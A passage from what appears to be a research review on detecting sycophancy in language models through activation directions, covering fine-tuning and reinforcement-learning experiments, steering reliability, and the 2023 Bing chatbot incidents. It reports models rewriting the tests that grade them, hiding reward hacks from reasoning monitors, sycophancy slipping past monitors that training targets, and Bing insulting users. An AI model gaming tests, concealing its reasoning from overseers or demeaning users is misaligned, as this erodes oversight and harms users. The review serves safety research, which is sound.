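Both judges found that Healer replies became much more common after supervised fine-tuning, but their estimates of how common differed widely. Enabler replies, which are closer to sycophancy, became less common. In the sycophancy tests, the fine-tuned model was less likely than the base model to abandon a correct answer but more likely to show the other two kinds of sycophancy, so no single sycophancy score could have tracked all three. Formatting may explain part of this change, because base models can't follow a chat format and Kumar and colleagues gave theirs a plain question-and-answer prompt.

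Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main source of sycophancy. On the three tests, OLMo already had 85% to 97% of its final level of sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning. They also scored the training data with a sycophancy direction extracted from the final model. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. These scores are only suggestive, since text can score high on a direction without teaching the model to behave that way, but a developer could run the same check before training starts.

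### Advice scored on trait directions

Kumar and colleagues computed projections for advice written by people and by their own fine-tuned models. They used a frozen OLMo-3-7B-Instruct as the reader, so the scores reflect only the text.

For the human advice, the projections broadly fitted the judged types. Enabler replies scored 0.38 standard deviations above average on the sycophancy direction and 0.41 above on optimism. Healer replies scored about half a standard deviation below average on impoliteness and apathy, while Doomer replies scored 0.75 and 0.65 above, respectively. The pattern was similar when a different judge sorted the replies. But the Enabler difference on sycophancy is small. If Enabler scores are normally distributed with the same spread as the scores for all advice, about a third of them fall below the overall average, so the sycophancy direction would classify individual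 replies poorly.

The fine-tuned models are a better test because training changed their behaviour considerably. One model learned to imitate human replies, and another learned from OLMo's own replies that a judge had selected. The team measured how often each model pushed back constructively when the situation called for it.

| Model | Constructive pushback when warranted | Change in sycophancy projection | Change in impoliteness projection |
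|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 16% | Reference | Reference |
| Trained on selected model replies | 43% | −0.02 SD | Within about ±0.3 SD |
| Trained on human replies | 57% | Not stated | +2.4 SD |

The model trained on selected replies became more than twice as likely to challenge people, but its sycophancy score hardly changed. Across all the models' replies, the sycophancy direction separated those with clear pushback from those with none only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.57). Steering the original model away from sycophancy raised warranted pushback only from 16% to 20%, while steering with a direction built from replies that pushed back raised it to 39%.

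The sycophancy direction may mostly represent flattery or an agreeable tone, so a reply could challenge someone's plan and still score the same. That would fit the evidence from other models that agreement and praise are separate. Developers who see a flat sycophancy score can therefore miss a large change in how readily a model challenges its users. Here the change was an improvement, but they might also fail to notice if a model stopped challenging people.

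The impoliteness direction did much better, separating replies that the judge considered contemptuous from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98. Projections onto it rose sharply in the model trained on human replies, along with those for apathy (+2.1) and evil (+1.5). In a blinded study, 178 participants also rated three models trained to imitate human advice at least one point higher than the original for potential harm, on a seven-point scale. When the human adviser had challenged the person constructively, the model trained on plain human replies gave a Doomer reply 64% of the time. A direction can evidently track a change in tone well when the change is large and the direction matches it.

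### Recognising the right approach without taking it

Kumar and colleagues' classifier, trained on the last prompt token, showed that OLMo could recognise when to challenge someone but rarely did. They ran the same comparison on their fine-tuned models. The table gives the share of situations in which the classifier and the model's replies each got the approach right, averaged over situations that called for support, challenge and practical help.

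| Model | Classifier on activations | Model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 65.4% | 30.8% |
| Trained on selected model replies | 63.6% | 34.9% |
| Trained on human replies | 67.8% | 23.4% |

Training on human replies slightly improved the classifier but made the replies worse. Classifier performance did not track behaviour for pushback either. A classifier detected whether pushback was warranted from each of the three models' activations, with an AUROC of about 0.89. But in the situations it flagged, the original model pushed back constructively only 19% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained on selected replies and 63% for the one trained on human replies.

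The gap is partly due to scoring. The classifier could choose only three labels, so it was always marked wrong when a reply was Enabler or Doomer. The activations also may not reveal much understanding. A classifier that used only the model's input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached 59.9%, so much of the information was already in the wording of the request.

Nghiem and colleagues read the same token and predicted behaviour well. Their score was the change in a model's average activation after training, and harmful fine-tuning shifted that average. Kumar and colleagues instead measured whether a model's activations distinguished one user's situation from another's. A model can keep that distinction through training but respond to it differently, for example by learning to reassure the people it would once have challenged.

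## How projections and behaviour separate under reinforcement learning

OpenAI blamed the sycophancy of its April GPT-4o update on the rewards used in training, so reinforcement learning experiments are closer to that case than supervised fine-tuning experiments. They are also a harder test for a persona direction. A model fine-tuned on sycophantic text has to learn to produce such text, but a model trained by reinforcement learning can raise its score in any way. If the reward comes from a judge that reads only text, the model can learn wording that scores well without changing its internal representation of sycophancy.

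### Training against a sycophancy judge

A small experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tested whether projections and behaviour change together. Each science question had two possible answers, and the user always backed the wrong one in a sentence beginning "I'm pretty sure the answer is". The model had to explain its reasoning briefly and choose an answer.

Each run used GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt (here four) and training makes those that beat the group's average reward more likely. In one run, the model received 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two other runs also subtracted a penalty for deferring to the user, equal to a hundredth of the 0-to-100 deference rating that GPT-4.1-mini gave each response. Each run lasted 200 steps.

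The experimenter then gave the original and trained models 200 new prompts of the same kind and measured the projection at layer 20 onto a sycophancy direction, which had already passed a steering check. The original model's projections averaged −15.96 with a standard deviation of 2.22. The last column of the table shows each change divided by 2.22.

| Reward | Correct answers | Judge's deference score | Projection | Projection in standard deviations |
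|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +3.5 points | −2.97 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Correctness and penalty, first seed | +5.0 points | −4.43 | +0.292 | +0.13 |
| Correctness and penalty, second seed | +8.0 points | −7.48 | +0.216 | +0.10 |

With the penalty, the judge rated the model as less deferential, but the projection indicated more sycophancy. Both changes were statistically significant in both seeds but small. A rise of 0.13 standard deviations moves an average response to about the 55th percentile of the original model's responses. On individual prompts, changes in the projection ranged from about −4 to +6.

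The significance tests also account only for variation across prompts, not across repeated training runs, and two penalised runs and one unpenalised run are too few to estimate the latter. In the first seed, the penalty lowered the judge's score by only about 1.5 points more than the correctness reward did alone, which is within the noise. Most of the improvement came from mildly deferential responses, whose scores fell below 5. The most deferential responses, with scores near 100, largely remained.

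The projection rose at all five layers the experimenter checked, and it rose more in the later ones. Activations also tend to be larger in later layers, which may explain part of the larger rise there.

### Same text, different verdicts

The rise in projection came almost entirely from the text of the penalised model's responses, not from changes to its weights. The experimenter checked this by using the original model as a frozen reader. In the first seed, the projection rose by 0.32 when the original model read the penalised model's responses and by 0.29 when the trained model read them. The model had therefore not learned to write less deferential text while becoming more sycophantic internally. The judge and the projection in effect gave conflicting results for the same responses.

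The judge's scores may be misleading, because the model was trained to lower them and the same judge graded the final test. The judge's instructions were to give a 0 to any response that disregarded the user's belief, so the model could have learned to avoid mentioning the belief instead of correcting it. Using a different judge for the final test would have been fairer.

But the answer key provides a third measure, and it supports the judge. The penalised models got 10 and 16 more questions right out of 200. With two options and a user who always backed the wrong one, each extra correct answer was one fewer endorsement of the user's mistake. Sycophantic agreement therefore seems to have fallen slightly, and the projection moved the wrong way as a measure of it. (The models may simply have learned to contradict users. Prompts in which the user was right would have shown whether they had.)

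The projection may have measured something other than deference to a stated belief, which was all the judge scored. The prompts used to extract the direction asked for praise, validation and flattery as well as agreement, and were paired with open-ended questions about subjects such as diet and social media. The experimenter wrote the judge's narrower rubric because a general one that covered flattery and validation gave scores near zero on such short scientific explanations. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement and praise have nearly perpendicular directions, so a model could endorse fewer mistakes while its prose became slightly warmer, and the broad direction might register only the warmth. Changes in length or formality could have a similar effect. Even a small change in style could produce a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, but nobody has tested these possibilities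 on the experiment's responses.

The separation could also have a more technical cause. The experimenter describes the extraction both as an average over all response tokens and as a reading of the last token. If the second description is right, the direction came from different positions than the ones it later scored, which could make the projection less accurate.

### Adding the projection to the reward

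If the two measures disagree because the reward includes only one of them, an obvious remedy is to include both. The experimenter trained another model with a second penalty, equal to the number of standard deviations by which a response's projection exceeded the original average, and used the original model to measure the projections.

The projection fell by 2.76, or 1.24 standard deviations. The judge's score fell by only 1.69 points, which was not statistically significant, and accuracy rose by half a percentage point. Judged by the projection alone, this was easily the least sycophantic of the trained models, even though it had improved the least on the judge's score and accuracy.

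The weighting explains much of this. Lowering the projection by one standard deviation earned as much reward as answering a question correctly, or as taking the judge's score from 100 to 0. On the held-out prompts, the model gained an average of about 0.91 points from the projection, 0.02 from the judge and 0.005 from correctness. The penalty also had no floor, so responses with projections below the original average earned a bonus, and lowering the projection further always increased the reward. The experimenter tried only one weighting and trained this version once, so a smaller penalty might have improved both measures.

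About 73% of the fall in the projection came from changes in the text the model wrote, and 27% came from changes in its weights. The weight-driven part is surprising because the reward used the original model's readings, so it did not directly reward this part of the fall. It may be a side effect of learning to write the new text. A developer who checked the finished model's own activations would have seen a larger apparent improvement than the text alone produced.

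### Why a monitor stops working when training uses it

A monitor detects a behaviour through a signal that usually accompanies it. Penalising the monitor's score makes flagged responses rarer, so the monitor misses a growing share of the sycophantic responses that remain. The formula from Shapira and colleagues, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × reward), gives a rough estimate of how fast this can happen.

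As an invented example, suppose 40% of a model's responses are sycophantic, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Training subtracts 1 point from the reward for every flagged response, with β = 3. In a second version, another part of the reward, such as user approval, adds 1 point for every sycophantic response.

| | Sycophantic responses | Responses flagged | Share of sycophantic responses that the monitor catches |
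|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 42% | 90% |
| Penalty for flagged responses | 10% | 3% | 31% |
| The same penalty, plus a reward for sycophancy | 68% | 21% | 31% |

In the second row, the penalty cuts sycophancy by three-quarters, but the monitor now misses most of what remains. In the third row, sycophancy rises from 40% to 68% while flagged responses fall by half, so a developer who watched only the monitor would conclude that the update was an improvement.

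Projections and behaviour can also separate more slowly, without any penalty in the reward. If a developer trains many candidates and releases the one with the lowest sycophancy score, it is selecting partly for sycophancy that the score misses. The developer can reduce this problem by training against one measure and reserving another for the release decision, provided the two don't miss the same kinds of sycophancy. Two directions extracted from the same prompts at neighbouring layers would probably miss the same kinds.

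### Training on written reasoning

Developers read the reasoning that many recent models write before answering, looking for signs of bad behaviour. Training can make this kind of monitoring unreliable as well. Hadida and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters), penalising reasoning that a judge considered sycophantic. The models learned to write reasoning that the judge accepted, but their final answers were still sycophantic. Hadida and colleagues measured only text, so their result doesn't show whether a projection would have been more reliable.

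Google found a similar effect when it trained on a model's written reasoning in a small run that was not part of any production model. Its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon describes the run in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

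If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. When Google hid the reasoning from the scoring process in a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the drop.

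### When the direction and the behaviour moved together

Projections sometimes still track behaviour under reinforcement learning. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that graded their code. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models began by rewriting the tests, but this mostly failed because their code didn't pass the new tests either. They went back to honest attempts for a while, but the problems were often too hard for them. After about 25 steps they returned to cheating, this time replacing the tests with print statements that could not fail. The pattern appeared in all five repetitions for both models.

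Wu and Tang extracted a "shortcut" direction from pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In one pair, one speaker plans to close support tickets without fixing the problem, because the metric rewards closures, while the other plans to fix it. The average projection onto this direction rose with the rate of cheating and stayed flat in models that could not edit the tests. The projection separated cheating responses from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored only 0.51 to 0.57, so the shortcut direction probably measured more than a change in style. The sycophancy experiment had no such controls.

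The choice of concept also mattered here. Projections onto a deception direction rose only modestly, with a lot of overlap between cheating and honest responses, and projections onto a direction for awareness of being evaluated rose in Phi but hardly at all in Llama. A developer who assumed that cheating would show up as deception would have had a much weaker monitor.

Training barely changed the directions. When Wu and Tang extracted them again from the trained models, each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. This suggests that an old direction can still be used on a new checkpoint, although 200 steps is a short run.

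Cheating was also easier to detect than sycophancy, because rewriting a test is a distinct act. Successful cheating went from uncommon to nearly universal in Phi, whereas the judge's deference score moved by less than 8 points out of 100. The programming reward encouraged cheating and did not penalise the model for showing signs of it, while the reward in the sycophancy experiment penalised the model for appearing deferential. GPT-4o's April update resembles the programming runs more closely in this respect, because a reward based on users' approval probably encouraged sycophancy and OpenAI has not described any penalty based on a sycophancy detector. An experiment that rewarded a model for users' approval and tracked its projection as the flattery grew would be a better guide to GPT-4o than either of these experiments.

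Wu and Tang then trained against their own direction and got better results than the sycophancy experiment did. They reduced the reward of any response whose shortcut score was above its group's average. The table compares this method with removing the direction from the activations while the model generated its training responses, and with applying a penalty from Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged the text of the responses.

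| Training | Phi: cheats when it can | Phi: solves problems honestly | Llama: cheats when it can | Llama: solves problems honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from the text judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from the shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
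| No access to the tests during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The projection penalty worked slightly better than the judge, and denying access to the tests worked far better than either. The strength of the penalty was critical. In Phi, doubling it cut cheating from 84.0% to 24.9%, and the reward values may explain why. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points before the penalty. If its shortcut score is one standard deviation above the group's average, the weaker penalty reduces its reward to 0.94 points, still more than the 0.5 for honest code that compiles but fails. The stronger penalty reduces it to −1.6.

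The penalty was also one-sided, so responses got no extra reward for scoring below average. Wu and Tang chose this design to avoid rewarding the model for suppressing its score, as the two-sided penalty did in the sycophancy experiment. Some incentive remains, because the model can still avoid the penalty on a cheating response by lowering that response's score to the average.

The paper reports scoring each response at the last token of the prompt. This must be a mistake, because every response in a group has the same prompt, so all the scores would be equal and the penalty would never apply. Presumably the score came from the end of the response.

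The penalty reduced cheating, which Wu and Tang measured directly by checking whether the models rewrote the tests. They did not report whether the shortcut score could still detect the remaining cheating, which occurred in about a quarter of Phi's responses. A direction that is useful in training may therefore need replacing as a monitor afterwards.

Steering uses a direction without training against it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered models away from reward hacking in settings with long contexts and external tools. This reduced reward hacking significantly without a comparable loss of capability, and directions extracted from programming tasks also worked in other domains. Steering a finished model leaves its weights fixed, so the model cannot learn to work around the direction. But steering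 changes the activations themselves, so a lower projection on that direction would no longer be evidence that the model behaves better.

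## Whether trait scores hold across prompts and contexts

A developer who scores two releases on a sycophancy direction chooses one set of prompts to extract the direction and another to test the releases. The score is of little use if other equally sensible prompts would have reversed the result. A reliable score should stay about the same when the developer repeats the extraction with fresh examples, rewords the prompts, or moves to other topics and longer conversations. The direction should also separate sycophantic responses from ordinary ones better than chance on examples not used to create it.

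The variation in trait scores between prompts has to be small compared with the differences between checkpoints. Stability alone is not enough, since a formula that gave every model a score of 5 would also be stable. When both checkpoints are scored on the same prompts, the choice of prompts distorts the measured drift between them only if it affects the two checkpoints differently.

Most research on reliability has tested steering rather than trait scores. These studies are indirect evidence about scores, because a direction can steer badly and still measure a trait well, or the reverse. But some of the causes of unreliable steering they identify would affect scores too.

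### Steering that backfires on some prompts

Early work on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual prompts in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They extracted vectors from 40 datasets with contrastive activation addition, the older multiple-choice method, and tested them on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. The effect varied widely within every dataset. In several, steering pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions.

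The answer format caused some of this variation. A and B were equally common as the trait answer in the training data, but the models were still easier to steer towards the trait when its answer had one particular letter. The favoured letter differed between datasets. The models showed a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". A monitor might likewise separate responses well in one format but badly in another.

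Tan and colleagues also tested prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. If the same is true of scores, an old direction will be least dependable after large changes in behaviour, when developers most need it.

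In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) extracted steering vectors from Llama 2 7B using seven types of prompt on 36 multiple-choice datasets. Some types included the answer, and others used instructions or worked examples to make the model favour one answer. Vectors from all seven types raised the trait on average, and no type was clearly the best. But about a third of individual answers moved the wrong way, from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Vectors built from the same questions with different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86.

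Low cosines matter more for scores than for steering. Two directions with a cosine of 0.07 are nearly perpendicular, so one can infer almost nothing about drift along one from drift along the other. Collecting more examples would not solve this, because repeated extractions with 200 to 500 examples of a single prompt type already gave vectors with a cosine above 0.99. A developer who repeated the extraction only with new questions would therefore think the direction was very stable and miss how much it depended on the prompt type.

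This uncertainty can be larger than the ordinary sampling error. In the earlier invented example, the drift was 0.6 with a standard error of 0.16. Suppose the developer extracts the direction again with different prompt designs, and the five drifts are 0.6, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Their standard deviation is about 0.27, so the uncertainty in any one of them is

√(0.16² + 0.27²) ≈ 0.31

The 95% interval around the original drift of 0.6 now runs from roughly 0 to 1.2, so the drift no longer clearly differs from zero. The average of the five drifts is 0.5, with an interval of about 0.1 to 0.9.

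### Why agreement between examples matters

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the data that predicted which vectors would steer reliably. The first is how well the examples agree. The vector is an average of activation differences, one for each example. Suppose one trait gives the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and another gives (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both pairs average to (1, 0). For the first trait, each difference has a cosine of 0.98 with the average, so the average describes both examples well. For the second, the cosine is only 0.45, because most of each difference cancels out in the average.

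The trait answer in a pair gets the higher projection only if the pair's difference has a positive cosine with the direction. If a fifth of the cosines are negative, the trait answer scores lower in a fifth of the pairs.

The second property is how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the direction, relative to the spread within each group. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a gap of one standard deviation gives an AUROC of 0.76, and a gap of two gives 0.92. The groups overlapped very little for the traits that were easiest to steer and considerably for the hardest.

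*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Such a behaviour would also be hard to measure with one projection. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and a single older model, but the quality of the approximation is easy to check for any new direction.

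Cosines with the average difference and counts of correctly ordered pairs can be misleading in small samples. If thirteen unrelated differences were at right angles to one another and equal in length, each would have a cosine of 0.28 with their average because it contributes to that average. All thirteen pairs would then be in the right order, even though the direction meant nothing.

### A direction that failed on new questions

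Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, show how convincing such a direction can look. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged each answer by expressing doubt, claiming expertise, sounding upset or saying that other people disagreed. Qwen replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 42% of cases, and Llama did so in 43%.

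The aim was to predict whether a model would give way from its activation at the last token of the prompt, just before its second answer. For each question on which a model had sometimes given way and sometimes held firm, the average "held firm" activation was subtracted from the average "gave way" activation, and these differences were then averaged over questions. Comparing activations within a question removes the effect of its topic.

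A pilot on Qwen used 26 cases of each kind, drawn from 13 questions. The direction separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.81, but nearly every layer did about as well, which was a warning sign. When each question was left out in turn and scored with a direction computed from the others, the AUROC fell to 0.53, about the same as guessing.

The direction had fitted chance differences. Each of Qwen's activations has 1,536 numbers, about 30 times the number of cases in the pilot, which had 52. Similarly, if 52 people were split into two groups by coin toss and measured in 1,536 ways, the groups would differ slightly on almost every measurement. A score that added up all these differences would separate the two groups, but it wouldn't predict which group a new person would join.

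A rough formula shows how the problem depends on sample size. If the labels are meaningless and the groups are equally large, the gap between them along the computed direction is about

2 × √(D / n) standard deviations

where n is the number of cases and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. D is usually far below the full 1,536, because many of the numbers rise and fall together. At the layer that Aamir and Bin Adil examined as their sample grew, the AUROC on the direction's own data started at 0.79, which meaningless labels would produce if D were about 17. With the same D, the formula predicts 0.62 for 355 cases. When they increased the sample from 52 to 355, the AUROC did fall to 0.62, so chance alone could account for both figures.

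Their protocol guards against this in four ways. They tested only on held-out questions, holding out all the cases from a question together because those cases are nearly duplicates. They also shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole analysis to see what AUROC meaningless labels would produce. As a positive control, they ran the same procedure on whether the prompt contained a challenge, a difference they knew was present. Finally, they decided in advance that a usable direction would need an AUROC of at least 0.70.

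| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the direction's own data | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| AUROC on held-out questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Upper limit expected from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| AUROC of the control direction on held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both directions failed. Qwen's scored slightly above the limit for shuffled labels, but that score was the best of 28 layers, and picking the best of many results tends to inflate it. The perfect control scores show that the procedure works on an obvious difference, since a challenge changes the length and format of the prompt, but not that it would find a subtle one. Aamir and Bin Adil estimate that a direction with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have comfortably exceeded the shuffled-label limit.

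The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may well represent this behaviour more clearly. Predicting a concession before the model writes it is also harder than recognising one afterwards, and Baez and colleagues' more successful probes classified finished replies. The result is therefore most relevant to scores taken at the last prompt token and to directions researchers have tested only on the examples they built them from.

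### Evidence that scores can be stable

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested trait scores directly and got better results. They measured the "Big Five" traits from human personality research in three open models. For each trait, they used prompts that encouraged it, discouraged it or were neutral, and an LLM judge scored the encouraged and discouraged answers. They then measured where the neutral activations fell between the other two groups along a persona direction. If the judge gave the discouraged answers 10 and the encouraged answers 90, and the neutral activations lay three-quarters of the way from the discouraged group to the encouraged group, the model's score would be 70.

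They repeated the measurement with ten sets of questions. The table compares the standard deviation of Qwen 2.5 7B's scores across those sets with the standard deviations for ten rewordings of a personality questionnaire and for a judge's ratings of open-ended answers.

| Trait | 120-item questionnaire | Judge's ratings | Activation-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 5.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
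| Extraversion | 12.8 | 15.3 | 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 9.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

The activation-based scores also varied least when Ma and colleagues rewrote the instructions that encouraged or discouraged each trait. They were stable enough to distinguish models. Qwen averaged 84 for openness and Llama 3 8B 94, a gap about ten times the variation between question sets.

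Part of the stability comes from the method, which keeps every score within the range set by the encouraged and discouraged answers. Stability also doesn't show that a score is accurate. Llama's neuroticism was 12 according to the judge and 32 according to its activations, although both methods' scores varied little. The experiments did not cover sycophancy, and most used a single question and answer instead of a conversation.

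*Neural Transparency* provides some direct evidence on sycophancy, as projections rose with the level of a trait that a system prompt requested. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.73 to 0.90) for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. With five evenly spaced levels, an R² of 0.56 means that the score for a single prompt is typically off by about one and a quarter levels. Averaging over many prompts would reduce that error. The R² values may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the layer.

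Shorter system prompts gave more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. This matters little when two checkpoints are compared using the same prompt. But when OpenAI added an instruction about flattery to GPT-4o's system prompt, a comparison of scores before and after the change could have reflected a difference in prompt length as well as the new instruction.

The main axis of drift that Nghiem and colleagues found was also stable, with a cosine of at least 0.91 when they reworded the extraction prompts or used only some of them. But that axis combines seven traits, so its stability doesn't guarantee that the sycophancy direction is stable by itself.

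### From short answers to emails, advice and tasks

Researchers usually extract persona directions from answers to short questions, but people also use chatbots to write documents and carry out tasks. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested whether directions extracted from short answers also work in longer texts. They used Chen and colleagues' pipeline to extract 36 directions for writing styles, then steered two open models as they wrote summaries and emails. Many styles were weaker than in the short answers, particularly in summaries. Writing in the second person carried over poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet became much stronger. They used different judges and rating scales for the short answers and the longer texts, so some of the change may come from the scoring.

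Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, had more success with behaviours such as taking financial risks and yielding to pressure. They extracted directions from scenarios where the model chose its own action. Across seven models, moving from strong negative to strong positive steering changed how often the model picked the target option by 80 percentage points in such scenarios, by 72 to 74 points when it advised someone else, and by 67 points when it carried out a task. Steering a choice between two options is probably easier than changing the style of a whole email.

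Liu and colleagues compared each unsteered model's profile across 20 behaviours and found that it differed between settings. Two halves of the same test correlated at 0.93 on average, so there was little measurement noise. Profiles from different settings correlated at only 0.76, and the correlation between personal choices and tasks was 0.63, so most of the difference between settings was real. If a model scores high on sycophancy in personal advice and low in coding, both scores may be correct.

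The wording of a challenge can change which model looks more sycophantic. Qwen gave way more often than Llama when Aamir and Bin Adil expressed simple doubt (50% to 38%), but less often when they sounded upset (38% to 52%). The two models answered somewhat different sets of questions, but the difference between the two challenges was statistically significant within each model.

A direction that steers well in a new setting might still be a poor measure of the trait there. Steering with the "evil" direction that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted from character descriptions raised the judge's score by 21.5 points in dialogues, even though its cosine similarity with the direction from dialogues was below 0.5. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar result for vectors meant to make a model acknowledge, in its written reasoning,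 a hint it had received. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector from one dataset worked on other datasets even though it didn't point in the same direction as the vectors from those datasets. How well steering worked depended mainly on the dataset the vector was applied to, not the one it came from.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, each of which scored above 0.95 on its own type of data. Probes for five kinds of truth worked well on one another's data but failed to detect sycophantic lying, and a probe for sycophantic lying failed on the five kinds of truth. Probes carried over better in base models than in chat models, which suggests that post-training separates sycophancy from other falsehoods. If so, a direction that works across contexts in one checkpoint may not work across them after more training.

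Mixing contexts during extraction can help trait scores hold across them. In Llama 3.1 8B, Baez and colleagues' probe for factual sycophancy did little better than guessing on sycophancy about opinions. A single probe trained on both kinds did at least as well on each as the specialised probes. But developers can only include contexts they think of, and memory and long conversations are easy to leave out.

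### When a direction reverses during a conversation

Long conversations can reverse a direction as well as weaken it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed written conversations to the model and tested the direction at successive points. It kept working on general science questions, but it reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation, where correct answers scored as less factual than incorrect ones.

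One of these conversations was a role play in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Another was about whether the model was conscious, and the reversal also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of that conversation. A conversation presented as a science fiction story had a much weaker effect. The training data for the direction included examples in which a user told the model to give the opposite of every true answer. These were meant to make the direction robust, but they did not prevent the reversal.

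Lampinen and colleagues studied factuality and ethics, not sycophancy, but the risk is still relevant because a direction for sycophantic agreement may partly represent falsehood. If a user gradually persuades a model of a delusion, the model's agreement might stop registering as false, and the sycophancy score could fall as the conversation gets worse. Giving both checkpoints the same conversation would not necessarily remove the error, since the direction might reverse in only one of them. Testing the direction on general questions partway through the conversation would not reveal the problem.

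### Checks for a retrospective score

Anyone who scores an old update already knows whether users complained about it, so they could try many layers, prompts and directions until one gave the expected answer. The following checks reduce that risk and the other sources of error.

1. **Fix the analysis first.** Choose the direction, layer, test prompts and alarm threshold before scoring the update. Then score several updates that caused no complaints in the same way.
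2. **Extract the direction several times.** Use new questions, reworded instructions and different types of prompt, and report the drift for each version. If the sign changes, the result depends on the prompts.
3. **Test on unseen topics.** Leave out whole questions or topics, not single responses, and check the labels by hand. When Aamir and Bin Adil graded answers by searching for the correct word, they missed many concessions, because "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains "Mars".
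4. **Compare with meaningless directions.** Shuffle the labels, extract new directions and measure the drift along each. Because most training moves activations somewhat, the real direction should show a clearly larger drift than the shuffled ones.
5. **Include honest agreement.** In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), 29% of the non-sycophantic training examples were replies that agreed with a user who was right. A probe that detects only agreement gets these wrong.
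6. **Include justified changes of mind.** Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models which deferred less to users also tended to accept fewer suggestions from reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. A lower score could therefore mean that a model has become more stubborn, not more honest.
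7. **Repeat the test in each important context, on both checkpoints.** Give each checkpoint matched pairs of flattering and plain replies after a short question, after a long conversation and with a user profile present. If the direction no longer ranks the flattering reply higher in one of these settings, leave that setting out of the score and test it by reading the model's answers instead.

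## Hostility, and traits nobody chose to measure

Chatbots have become hostile as well as sycophantic. The two best-known cases are Microsoft's Bing in February 2023 and xAI's Grok in July 2025, and neither company attributed the behaviour to new weights. Comparing checkpoints would therefore not have shown what changed.

### Bing and Grok

Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, to a group of testers in February 2023, and it soon began insulting some of them. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) reports that, in one conversation, it complained to an Associated Press reporter about coverage of its errors, called him ugly and short, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. According to Fortune (2023), it also called him "one of the most evil and worst people in history". It told Kevin Roose of the New York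 Times that its name was Sydney, that it loved him, and that he did not really love his spouse.

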